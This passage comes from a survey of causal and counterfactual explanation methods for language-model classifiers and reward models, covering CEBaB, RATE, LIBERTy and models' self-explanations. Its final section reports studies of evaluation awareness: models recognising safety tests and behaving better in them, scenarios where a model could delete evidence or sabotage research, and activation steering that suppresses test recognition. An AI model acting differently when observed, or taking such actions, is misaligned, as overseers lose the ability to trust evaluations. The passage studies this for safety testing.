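| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
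| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues named matching the best method overall, though its lead is narrow by these figures. The mean of its three errors is 0.62, compared with 0.64 for S-Learner, 0.71 for INLP and 0.77 for CausaLM. S-Learner has the lowest L2 distance. INLP has a slightly lower cosine distance than matching, but the difference is within the variation between runs, so they count it as a tie. Matching did much better when the classifier only had to separate good reviews from bad ones, with an L2 distance for BERT of 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the next best method.

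INLP does well on direction, but its norm difference is worse than random guessing's. Its L2 distance and norm difference are also close together, which suggests that most of its estimates were far too small. An auditor could use such estimates to tell which ratings an aspect makes more likely, but not how much more likely.

CausaLM didn't have the lowest error on any of the three distances for this classifier. It had the lowest error only once in the whole study, on L2 distance for an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) with three rating classes. In that case, its cosine distance was 1.00, its L2 distance 0.53 and its norm difference 0.52, which again suggests that it predicted almost no effect.

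### Why INLP did better than CausaLM

Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP benefits from its close connection to the model it explains. INLP edits that model's representations, and matching runs the same model on both texts, whereas CausaLM trains a new encoder and classifier. The suggestion is consistent with the problem described earlier, that CausaLM's two classifiers can disagree at random.

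It can't be the whole explanation, however. S-Learner imitates the original model with a simple regression and doesn't use its internal representations, yet its estimates were among the best. INLP also lost its advantage on GPT-2, where its cosine distance was 1.00 and CausaLM's was 0.82. CausaLM's adversarial term had a weight of 0.1 in this study, a tenth of what Feder and colleagues had used, so training pushed the encoder less strongly to remove the aspect.

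Both methods have a more basic limitation, which is that they can only erase. Each aspect in CEBaB can change in six ways, such as from negative to positive or from unknown to negative, but an erased representation corresponds at best to "unknown". If a review complains about the food, INLP gives the same estimate for making the food good as for leaving it out. For BERT, making the food good raises the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and leaving it out raises it by 1.00, so one estimate can't be right for both. If the review never mentions the food, a perfect eraser would change nothing, so the estimated effect of adding praise or a complaint would be zero.

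This also helps to explain INLP's mixed scores. "Unknown" lies roughly midway between negative and positive, so an estimate that stops there can have the right direction but only about half the right size. Norm difference penalizes that error, but cosine distance doesn't. Matching and S-Learner know which value the aspect should take, an advantage unrelated to how well they handle the model's representations. A fairer test of erasure would have used only the changes that end in "unknown".

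### Learning from counterfactual texts

None of the methods in the first comparison learned from CEBaB's rewritten reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on those reviews gives better estimates. A causal proxy model is a copy of the classifier, trained further on two tasks. It has to match the original classifier's output on an ordinary review. When it also receives an instruction to change one aspect, it has to match the original classifier's output for the rewritten review. Once trained, the proxy needs only the original review and the instruction.

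One version of the proxy receives the instruction as an extra token at the end of the review, with a different token for each change, such as "service becomes positive". The other version receives the instruction through its activations. In BERT, Wu and colleagues take one vector of 768 coordinates in layer 10 and assign 192 of them to each of the four aspects. To make the service positive, they run the proxy on any review that praises the service, copy the 192 service coordinates, and paste them into the proxy's vector for the original review. The later layers then compute the prediction.

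This method changes a concept's value by editing activations, without first having to find where the model encodes the concept. Training forces the proxy to put the information about service in the chosen coordinates, because they are its only source of information about the change. The drawback is that the edit works in the proxy and not in the original classifier. A proxy can accurately predict how the original would respond to a new text without computing the response in the same way.

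Wu and colleagues trained the proxies on 19,684 pairs of related human-written texts. They also tried 74,574 pairs of separate reviews whose labels differed in only one aspect, which are much cheaper to obtain. For the five-class BERT classifier, the errors were:

| Method | Training pairs | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each distance | none | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
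| S-Learner | human-written | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Proxy with extra token | matched by label | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Proxy with extra token | human-written | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Proxy with edited activations | human-written | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The top row combines the best figures from different methods, and no single method had achieved them all. The proxies beat this composite for all four kinds of classifier in the study. S-Learner hardly improved when given the human-written texts as extra data, so the gain didn't come just from having more reviews. When the proxy with edited activations was trained without the counterfactual task, its L2 distance rose from 0.45 to 0.79, which eliminated its advantage.

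The proxies also predicted ratings about as well as the original classifiers, so Wu and colleagues proposed replacing the original classifier with a proxy, so that the explanation concerns the model that makes the decisions. For RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the L2 distance of the proxy with edited activations fell from 0.47 when it was used to explain the original classifier to 0.37 when it was used to explain its own predictions.

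A method that required no training came close to these results. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to rewrite each review, and ran the original classifier on the new text. The prompt contained six examples of the desired change, including one that changed "Great food, poor and very snobbish service" to "Great food, very good service." For RoBERTa, the GPT-3 method had errors of 0.39, 0.48 and 0.28 on the three distances, almost the same as the 0.39, 0.47 and 0.29 of the proxy with edited activations. For the LSTM, it had lower errors than that proxy on all three.

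The quality of the examples in the prompt mattered a great deal. When the prompt instead showed pairs of unrelated reviews matched by label, GPT-3's L2 distance on the LSTM rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Such pairs teach the model to write a different review with the right labels rather than to edit the one it is given. Some of the human examples were poor too. In one, the worker was supposed to add praise for the service but only deleted the complaint about the server.

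### Asking a language model for the rewrite

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) made rewriting by a language model their main method, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model of the time. They gave the model the aspect to change and its old and new values, and told it to hold the confounding concepts fixed. One version of the prompt contains only these instructions. Another adds three human-written examples of changes to the same aspect, so all four aspects require 12 human edits in total.

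The causal graph determines what the prompt should hold fixed. To change the service, the prompt should hold the other three aspects fixed but let the star rating change, because the rating depends on all four. If the model had to improve the service and keep the rating at three stars, it might make the food worse to compensate.

The prompt needs a different instruction for a concept that lies on the path from the changed concept to the text. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes to a doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, where the cough may have caused the sore throat. To measure the direct effect of the cough, the model must weaken the cough and keep both other symptoms. To measure the total effect, the prompt fixes only the loss of taste and includes a note that a cough can affect the throat. In their trial of the total-effect prompt, GPT-4 left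 the sore throat nearly unchanged in one rewrite and made it milder in another. Both outcomes are plausible, but the average is correct only if the model produces each one as often as it occurs in real patients, which the prompt does not ensure.

### Order-faithfulness

Researchers often want to know which of two concepts matters more, for example whether a hiring model gives more weight to gender than to experience. Gat and colleagues turned this into a minimum requirement for explanation methods. A method S is order-faithful if, for any two changes C₁ and C₂,

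E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

where CaCE is the causal concept effect and E is the average over possible datasets. The scores can be on any scale as long as they put the changes in the right order.

Methods that rely on correlations can fail this test however much data they have. Suppose that in every collected review, good service appears together with praise for the wine list, and bad service never does. One classifier adds a star for good service, while another ignores service and adds a star for praise of the wine list. Both give the same ratings to all the collected reviews, so a method that uses only those reviews, their ratings and their service labels must give service the same score for both classifiers. But the true effect of service is one star for the first classifier and zero for the second. If both also add half a star for good decor, service should rank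 above decor for the first and below it for the second, so the method must get the order wrong for one of them.

A rewritten review that changes the service and keeps the wine list would tell the classifiers apart. Gat and colleagues prove the general result by adding a hidden confounder that leaves all the observed data unchanged but reverses the order of two effects. (The published construction has two signs the wrong way round, so the confounder increases the effect it is meant to reduce. Exchanging the signs repairs the proof.)

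They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, but this follows from how they define an approximate counterfactual. The definition requires

f(x̃) = f(x′) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

where x̃ is the approximation, x′ is the true counterfactual and ε is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the estimated effects are correct on average, so their order is correct too. Real rewrites may not meet this condition. Suppose that service is worth 0.5 stars and decor 0.4, but the language model always leaves a trace of the old complaint when it improves the service. If this lowers the estimate for service to 0.35, decor will wrongly rank first, and collecting more rewrites won't help.

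Matching can break the condition in the same way. In the wine-list example, every available review with bad service also lacks praise for the wine, so any match changes both the service and the wine praise. The theorem is therefore a good reason to seek counterfactuals, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular source of them is good enough.

### Teaching a model to find better matches

Generating a new text for every explanation is slow, so Gat and colleagues also used ChatGPT to train a better matching method. Ordinary measures of text similarity can be misleading here. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a good stand-in with better service is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service", because it has the right value for every aspect. "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" shares more words with the original, but it drops the decor and leaves the service unchanged.

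They trained an encoder to place texts in the right order of closeness to the original:

1. ChatGPT's rewrites with the correct aspect changed.
2. Real reviews whose other aspects match the original.
3. ChatGPT's rewrites with the wrong aspect changed.
4. Real reviews whose other aspects don't match.

The wrong rewrites rank above the mismatched reviews because they at least keep the original's style. Training uses a contrastive loss, which is low when the preferred text is much more similar to the original than the other text:

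L = −log[exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ))]

Here s₊ and s₋ are the cosine similarities of the preferred and the other text to the original, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.31. If the second falls to 0.5, the loss is 0.02. The full objective adds six such terms to cover the pairs of the four groups. After training, the method selects the reviews with the desired value of the aspect and takes the one closest to the original, so it needs no language model to write text.

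### The scores of 2023

Gat and colleagues explained five classifiers, which were BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the errors for BERT with one counterfactual per review, except in the last two columns. Those show the average of the three distances over all five classifiers, with one counterfactual per review and with ten.

| Source of the counterfactual | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference | Average, one | Average, ten |
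|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on labels | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

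Rewriting was far more accurate than matching, but Toker and colleagues later found matching more accurate on other datasets. These figures come from language models several generations old, so they don't show how well a current model would rewrite a review.

T5, a much smaller language model from Google, did best after training on CEBaB's own human rewrites. Some of its lead may come from learning how the crowdworkers usually turn a complaint into praise. That would make its texts resemble the reference texts, whether or not the original diner would have written them.

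Averaging ten counterfactuals helped every method, as expected if part of the error is random. With matching, each matched review has its own irrelevant differences, which partly cancel out. For BERT, label matching's L2 distance fell from 0.81 to 0.68, below S-Learner's 0.74 in the original comparison, although the two studies divided the data differently. ChatGPT's rewrites gained less from averaging, probably because ten rewrites of the same review tend to share the same flaws. Some of the remaining error must also come from the benchmark, since each estimate is compared with the work of a single human editor. Toker and colleagues likewise object that CEBaB's reference effects are approximations.

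The learned matching method was limited mostly by the reviews available to it. When the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the collection, its average error fell from 0.52 to 0.09, so it could usually recognize a good counterfactual when one was available. In practice, nobody has those texts in advance. When the method could choose only from ordinary reviews, leaving ChatGPT's rewrites out of training raised the L2 distance only from 0.65 to 0.66. The rewrites made more difference when the collection contained misleading near-copies. In that case, an encoder trained without wrong rewrites had an L2 distance of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the full method.

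Because CEBaB covers only restaurant reviews, Gat and colleagues built a second test from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change. The classifiers predicted whether a tweet supported or opposed the subject, and the concepts were the writer's age, gender and job. GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals, for instance by rewriting a tweet about feminism to sound as though a farmer had written it. Rewriting by ChatGPT again had the lowest average error, 0.39 against 0.59 for learned matching. But the reference texts now came from a language model made by the same company as ChatGPT. If the two models share a stereotype of how farmers write, their agreement counts as accuracy.

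## Errors in counterfactuals written by language models: reward models and the LIBERTy benchmark

Some errors in rewritten texts don't average out, however many texts a researcher collects. For example, GPT-4o tends to correct spelling when it rewrites a text, even if the prompt tells it to change only the sentiment. If the originals contain many typing errors, comparing them with their rewrites measures the effect of better spelling as well as the effect of changed sentiment.

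In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score the quality of a response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models, so a reward model that scores responses higher just for being longer can lead a chatbot to pad its answers. The researchers wanted to know how strongly concepts like length, sentiment and helpfulness affect the scores.

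### Rewriting twice

The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) has a language model change the concept in a text and then change it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original's.

Suppose a reward model gives every movie review 4 points, adds 1 if the review is positive, and subtracts 2 if it contains typing errors. A positive review with typing errors then produces these scores:

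| Text | Sentiment | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | positive | yes | 3 |
| First rewrite | negative | no | 4 |
| Second rewrite | positive | no | 5 |

The original scores 1 point less than the first rewrite, which suggests that the reward model gives positive reviews lower scores. The second rewrite scores 1 point more than the first, which is the true effect of sentiment. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so correcting the spelling doesn't affect this comparison.

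For a negative review, the first rewrite is positive, so RATE subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. It then averages the differences over all texts.

### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives correct averages under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of a rewrite follow the same distribution whichever way the concept changes. The other is that the score is a sum of two parts:

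R = g(C, Z) + s(ξ)

Here C is the concept, Z stands for the properties that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and ξ stands for those it may change, such as spelling. The expected difference between the two rewrites is

g(1, Z) + E[s(ξ)] − g(0, Z) − E[s(ξ)] = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z)

which is the effect of the concept. Gat and colleagues' proof about approximate counterfactuals required the errors to average out to zero. RATE allows a nonzero average, provided that it is the same in both rewrites.

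Writing the reward as a sum assumes that its terms do not interact. Suppose a cleanly typed review scores 5 if positive and 4 if negative, and typing errors lower the score by 2 points in a positive review but only 1 in a negative one. Both versions of a badly typed review would then score 3, so sentiment has no effect on its score. RATE would still report an effect of 1 point, because it compares only versions whose typing errors GPT-4o has corrected.

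The first assumption also implies that a second rewrite adds no further side effects. If each rewrite instead added polish worth 0.3 points, RATE would overestimate the effect by 0.3 points for reviews that start out positive and underestimate it by 0.3 points for those that start out negative. The two errors cancel in the overall average if the groups are equal in size, but Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for each group, where the errors remain.

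Side effects that depend on the direction of the change are harder to deal with. In one of the published samples, GPT-4o made a chatbot's answer more negative by turning a list of what a criminal justice degree prepares people for into a list of what it does not. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. RATE would attribute the difference of 0.070 to sentiment, but the negative version is presumably also less accurate. Rewriting back restores the accuracy along with the sentiment, so comparing the two rewrites does not cancel this side effect. Reber and colleagues noticed that sentiment was poorly defined for some of these chatbot answers and used other texts for their main comparison of reward models.

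### Tests with known answers

To check the method, the researchers tested it on a concept whose effect they knew: whether a movie review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with errors in 30 percent of its words, scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with one rewrite gives the vowel an effect of −2.0, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives zero.

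The same happened on average. As the researchers added more errors, both the comparison of averages and the single rewrite showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

Another test treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which was again expected to be close to zero. It used about 9,000 reviews, selected in proportions that ranged from no relationship between length and sentiment to a perfect one, where every positive review was long and every negative review was short. The estimate from comparing averages changed greatly with the proportions. The estimate from a single rewrite stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate remained stable.

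A method that always returned zero would pass both tests. The researchers therefore measured the effect of helpfulness on a reward model, where they expected a positive result, and made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. RATE's estimate stayed roughly constant, and the estimate from a single rewrite was only slightly less stable. This shows that the correlation did not distort RATE's estimate, but the true size of the effect was unknown, so the researchers could not check whether the estimate was accurate.

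For widely used reward models, comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Researchers often criticize reward models for favouring long answers, but Reber and colleagues suggest that much of this apparent bias comes from the evaluation data. One of the models they tested was designed to correct a length bias in another, and by RATE's estimates the improvement was smaller than it had appeared.

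Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60. However, the result is an average over many texts. For a single text, the two rewrites may have different side effects, and there are no other texts to average out the difference.

### Counterfactuals from an explicit causal model

RATE can cancel the rewriter's unwanted changes, but it can't add necessary ones that the rewriter missed. For example, if gender influences education in the process that produced a set of CVs, a counterfactual that changes an applicant's gender may also need to change her degree. If the rewriter leaves the degree unchanged in both directions, RATE can't correct the omission.

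Toker and colleagues built the LIBERTy benchmark to test whether explanation methods get such consequences right. They wrote a structural causal model for each of three kinds of text: interviews with nurses about their work, posts on a medical forum and personal statements from job applicants. In a structural causal model, an equation computes each concept from the concepts that influence it and a random number called noise. GPT-4o then writes the text from the concept values.

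GPT-4o would write much the same statement for every applicant if it had only the concept values. The researchers therefore also give it a persona, with details such as the applicant's reasons for choosing the career, and a template that sets the order of topics. Another language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, made 990 personas for the CVs and derived 1,235 templates from 342 real personal statements.

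A structural counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Keep the noise, persona and template from the original.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

GPT-4o runs deterministically, always picking the most probable next word. If it chose words at random, the second text could differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the concept, and nobody could hold that randomness fixed.

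### What a change of gender should change

In the CV model, gender influences education directly and everything else only through education. For a white woman between 33 and 44, the model codes race as 2, age as 1 and gender as 0 (a man's gender would be 1). The table uses the published equations, with invented noise as the last number in each calculation. The model rounds every result to a whole number and converts it to a category.

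| Concept | Calculation | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + 0.2 | 1.4, bachelor's | 1.8, master's |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + 0.5 | 1.3, 6–10 years | 1.6, 11–25 years |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + 0.25 | 0.95, medium | 1.4, medium |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status − 0.35 | 0.15, no | 0.35, no |
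| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + 0 | 0.3, no | 0.6, yes |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + 0.1 | 0.7, potential hire | 1.6, recommended |

The correct counterfactual has a higher degree, longer experience and a certificate, and the applicant moves up a grade. An editor who changed only "woman" to "man" would miss all of this. (The equations draw loosely on US labour statistics, and Toker and colleagues don't claim that they describe real applicants.)

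The outcome depends on noise that cannot be determined from the text. If the noise for education were −0.2 instead of 0.2, the results would be 1.0 and 1.4, and the applicant would have a bachelor's degree either way. Under the benchmark's equations, the degree should change for somewhat more than half of the women who share this applicant's race, age and education, but a rewriter cannot determine whether this applicant is one of them. Other methods that work from the text have the same problem, so some of the error on LIBERTy is unavoidable, though Toker and colleagues treat the distance from a perfect score as room for improvement.

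LIBERTy measures the total effect of gender. An employer checking for discrimination may instead want the direct effect, with qualifications held fixed, and the correct edit would then change only the gender.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use one language model to write counterfactual questions that test whether another model's explanations mention the concepts that influence its answers. They assume that each concept can change without affecting the others. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It picked the woman 74 percent of the time, and its explanations never mentioned gender. When the researchers swapped the genders but kept the qualifications in place, it still picked the woman, who was now the other candidate, 70 percent of the time. This bias would have been much harder to see if the qualifications had changed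 along with gender.

### How the methods scored

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They trained three, DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, on LIBERTy's texts and only prompted the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the rewrites for the generation method. The best of the matching methods used an encoder fine-tuned to predict the outcome, such as the applicant's quality, and picked the three most similar texts with the desired value of the concept.

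The error in the table is the average of CEBaB's three distances, so lower is better. Order-faithfulness here is the share of pairs of concept changes that a method ranks correctly, so higher is better. The last two columns cover only disease detection with the three fine-tuned models, the only setting in which the researchers ran LEACE.

| Method | Error, all | Order-faithfulness, all | Error, disease | Order-faithfulness, disease |
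|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matching, general-purpose encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| LEACE | not run | not run | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching with the fine-tuned encoder was clearly the most accurate method. Rewriting ranked the effects about as well as guessing, and even matching with a general-purpose encoder ranked them better.

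The overall averages for disease detection are misleading when used to compare rewriting with LEACE. Rewriting averaged 0.67 for error and 0.36 for order-faithfulness, while LEACE averaged 0.65 and 0.46, so LEACE appears to be better on both. But rewriting's averages include Llama and GPT-4o, on which it did especially badly and LEACE was never tested. On the three models where both were tested, rewriting had the lower average error and the two methods were about equal in order-faithfulness. Rewriting's average error was lower because of Qwen, where its error was 0.59 and LEACE's was 0.87. LEACE had the lower error on T5, at 0.46 against 0.54, and the two were nearly tied on DeBERTa.

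On disease detection, rewriting had an order-faithfulness of 0.10 for Llama and 0.31 for GPT-4o, both worse than guessing. Ties are a likely cause. If a model's answer stays the same after two different rewrites, both estimated effects are zero, and the measure apparently counts this tie as an error when the true effects differ.

The test may also have been unfair to LEACE. According to the implementation notes, Toker and colleagues fitted the eraser to vectors from each model's final layer but applied it at the embedding layer, where the model first turns words into vectors. LEACE's guarantee holds only for the vectors used to fit it. If the notes are accurate, the edit may have left much of the symptom in place and removed something else. Each symptom could also be absent, mild or strong, but LEACE can only erase, a limitation INLP also had on CEBaB.

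### Why rewriting lost its lead

On CEBaB's restaurant reviews, rewriting by a language model was far more accurate than matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal on LIBERTy to how people wrote CEBaB's reference texts. Crowdworkers and language models both start from an existing review and change as little as possible, so a high score on CEBaB may only show that a model edits the way people do. On LIBERTy, the language model has to reproduce the consequences of a causal model it has never seen.

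LIBERTy's results don't fit well with the explanation that wrong causal assumptions are the main problem. If they were, rewriting should do best on disease detection, where five of the seven symptoms influence no other concept, so a rewriter can usually change one symptom and leave the rest alone. But rewriting's average error for the three fine-tuned models was highest there, at 0.59, compared with 0.57 on CVs and 0.43 on the interviews with nurses, where gender, race and age each influence several other concepts.

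Toker and colleagues tested four versions of the rewriting prompt on the CVs. The version that asked only for the change gave an error of 0.59. Another, which also specified which concepts must stay fixed and which may change in response, gave 0.57, and they used it for the main comparison because they considered it the best. However, their results show a lower error, 0.54, for a version they call "Fix All", although its published wording only lists the concepts and adds that some may need adjusting. The fine-tuned matching method still did much better than rewriting with this prompt, with an error of 0.28 on the same models.

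Part of the remaining error probably comes from the reference texts. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, and a small change in its instructions can alter many sentences. In one published pair, an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium, but the new statement also adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement. A rewriter that changed only the sentence about her background would score worse for leaving out these achievements.

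Under LIBERTy's definition, the achievements are part of the effect of status because GPT-4o is part of the causal model. But for someone who wants to know how a hiring model responds to status, the achievements are side effects of the kind RATE is designed to cancel.

### Synthetic texts as a standard

All of LIBERTy's texts are synthetic, so its rankings may not apply to human writing. Toker and colleagues call their references "silver" rather than "gold" for this reason. They argue that a simplified causal graph does no harm, because an explanation has to be true of the model under study, not of the world. They add that language models now write a growing share of the text that other models process.

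Thirteen annotators also checked the texts. They found that 94 percent of the concept values were stated or implied, and rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility. The CVs scored lowest on both measures, at 85 percent and 4.1. Missing values matter for the effect estimates because if a statement doesn't mention the applicant's race, changing her race in the causal model may change the text only through its effect on her education.

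The reply about the causal graph is convincing, but it doesn't address how the texts were written, which may favour matching. Every candidate match comes from GPT-4o and follows the same kinds of template as the reference text. Real CVs vary much more, so a good match would be harder to find. A rewrite is GPT-4o's prose edited by Gemini, and a classifier trained only on GPT-4o's prose may react to the difference in style.

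How well matching works also depends on the model being explained. Matching used a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the outcome, and the method's average error was 0.16 when the model being explained was another DeBERTa trained for the same task. The error rose to 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.58 for rewriting on GPT-4o. When GPT-4o judged the CVs, rewriting had a lower error than matching (0.43 against 0.50), although matching still ranked the effects slightly better.

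LIBERTy has a causal model behind its text, which CEBaB lacks, but it doesn't use human prose as CEBaB does. A benchmark with both is hard to imagine, because nobody can rerun the process that led a person to write a CV.

### Models that explain their own decisions

A researcher can also ask a model to write counterfactuals for its own decisions. For example, if a model predicts that a patient with a blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, a doctor might ask what would have to change for it to predict low risk. The reply might be that a pressure of 110 would be enough. Getting this answer takes one more prompt, and anyone can check it by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

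In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven models, including OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. They used simple prediction tasks about income, house prices and heart disease, each with two to four features. The tasks were small enough to collect a model's prediction for every possible combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each decision.

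When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that reversed their prediction, but it usually changed far more than necessary. In 46 percent of cases, o3 described the largest house in the dataset when asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million. Such an answer reveals almost nothing about where the model's threshold lies.

When asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that reversed it fell from 97 to 36 percent on average. Across all models and tasks, only 15 percent of counterfactuals were the smallest possible, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task.

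The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the failures. The o3 model could compare distances perfectly, so its failures did not come from an inability to judge which change was smallest. Llama 3.3's predictions were stable enough that 91 percent of its failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no case where the model tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to make that prediction raised its success on house prices only from 21 to 23 percent.

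Mathematics was harder still for the seven open models tested in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025). When asked to revise school problems so that the answer became a given number, most succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. Llama 3.1, for example, had to produce a problem with the answer 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and the model got 26 when it solved the problem in a new conversation. The check needs a new conversation because the models gave the requested answer much more often when they could still see the earlier exchange.

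Larger models do better at reversing their own predictions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. On movie reviews, the success rate rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89 percent for the largest. Across the study, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Asking the models to first list the words behind their decision made the edits smaller in most cases and brought them closer to the words people had marked as important. But it lowered the success rate in 9 of 20 comparisons with the plain prompt, including every comparison for the three largest Qwen models.

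A high success rate on movie reviews is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because any competent writer can turn a negative review into a clearly positive one, and a competent classifier will then change its answer. The house-price task separates self-knowledge from writing skill because the researchers knew how large a change was needed. The 2026 study has no such measure, and its models date from 2024.

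Tests with newer models have mostly used ordinary explanations instead of self-written counterfactuals. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked whether reading a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer, in this case another language model, to predict its decision on a similar case. The measure is

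gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, it removes 30 percent of the errors, and the gain is 0.3.

The gain was between 0.11 and 0.37 for every model. A model's own explanations also helped 2 to 4 percentage points more than those from other models that had given the same answer, so the models apparently have some knowledge of their own behaviour that other models lack. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. It did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

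For the similar cases, the researchers used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. They had tried generating the counterfactuals with a language model, following Matton and colleagues' method, but on breast cancer data the model produced patients with medically inconsistent details.

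## Evaluation awareness: editing activations or rewriting the test

Before releasing a language model, developers place it in invented situations where it could do harm. In one such test, the model works for a company and can delete the files that would expose its own misconduct. If the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, it will look safer than it is.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure its effect, researchers need a counterfactual in which the model has the same incentive to misbehave but doesn't recognize the situation as a test. They can edit the model's activations during the test, or rewrite the test until it looks like a real situation.

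The problem became pressing in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model refused or objected in about 13 percent of simulated conversations because it suspected a test or a trick. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in other scenarios, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios for the later Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognized them as tests. Leaving out the conversations in which a model voices suspicion would not be enough, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

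### Subtracting the direction for a test

To edit the activations, researchers first write two prompts that differ in whether the situation is a test. One of Anthropic's pairs described the model as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, or simply as having a conversation. Subtracting the second prompt's activation from the first gives a direction v. During the test, the researchers then replace each activation h with

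h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the edit. This is called steering. It requires no trained probe, but unlike erasure, it moves every activation by the same amount. With v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the vector (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), which still points towards "test", while (0.5, 1) becomes (−1.5, 1), well past zero. One strength is therefore unlikely to suit every text.

Anthropic tried 14 directions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four came from contrasting prompts. The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and the labels for these ten included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Some of these features had become more active on safety tests during training.

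The table shows results for three sets of scenarios. A misaligned action is one that the scenario encourages but the model's developers would not want, such as deleting evidence.

| Scenarios | Voiced awareness, no edit | Misaligned actions, no edit | Misaligned actions, edited | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, by direction | about 11% |
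| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

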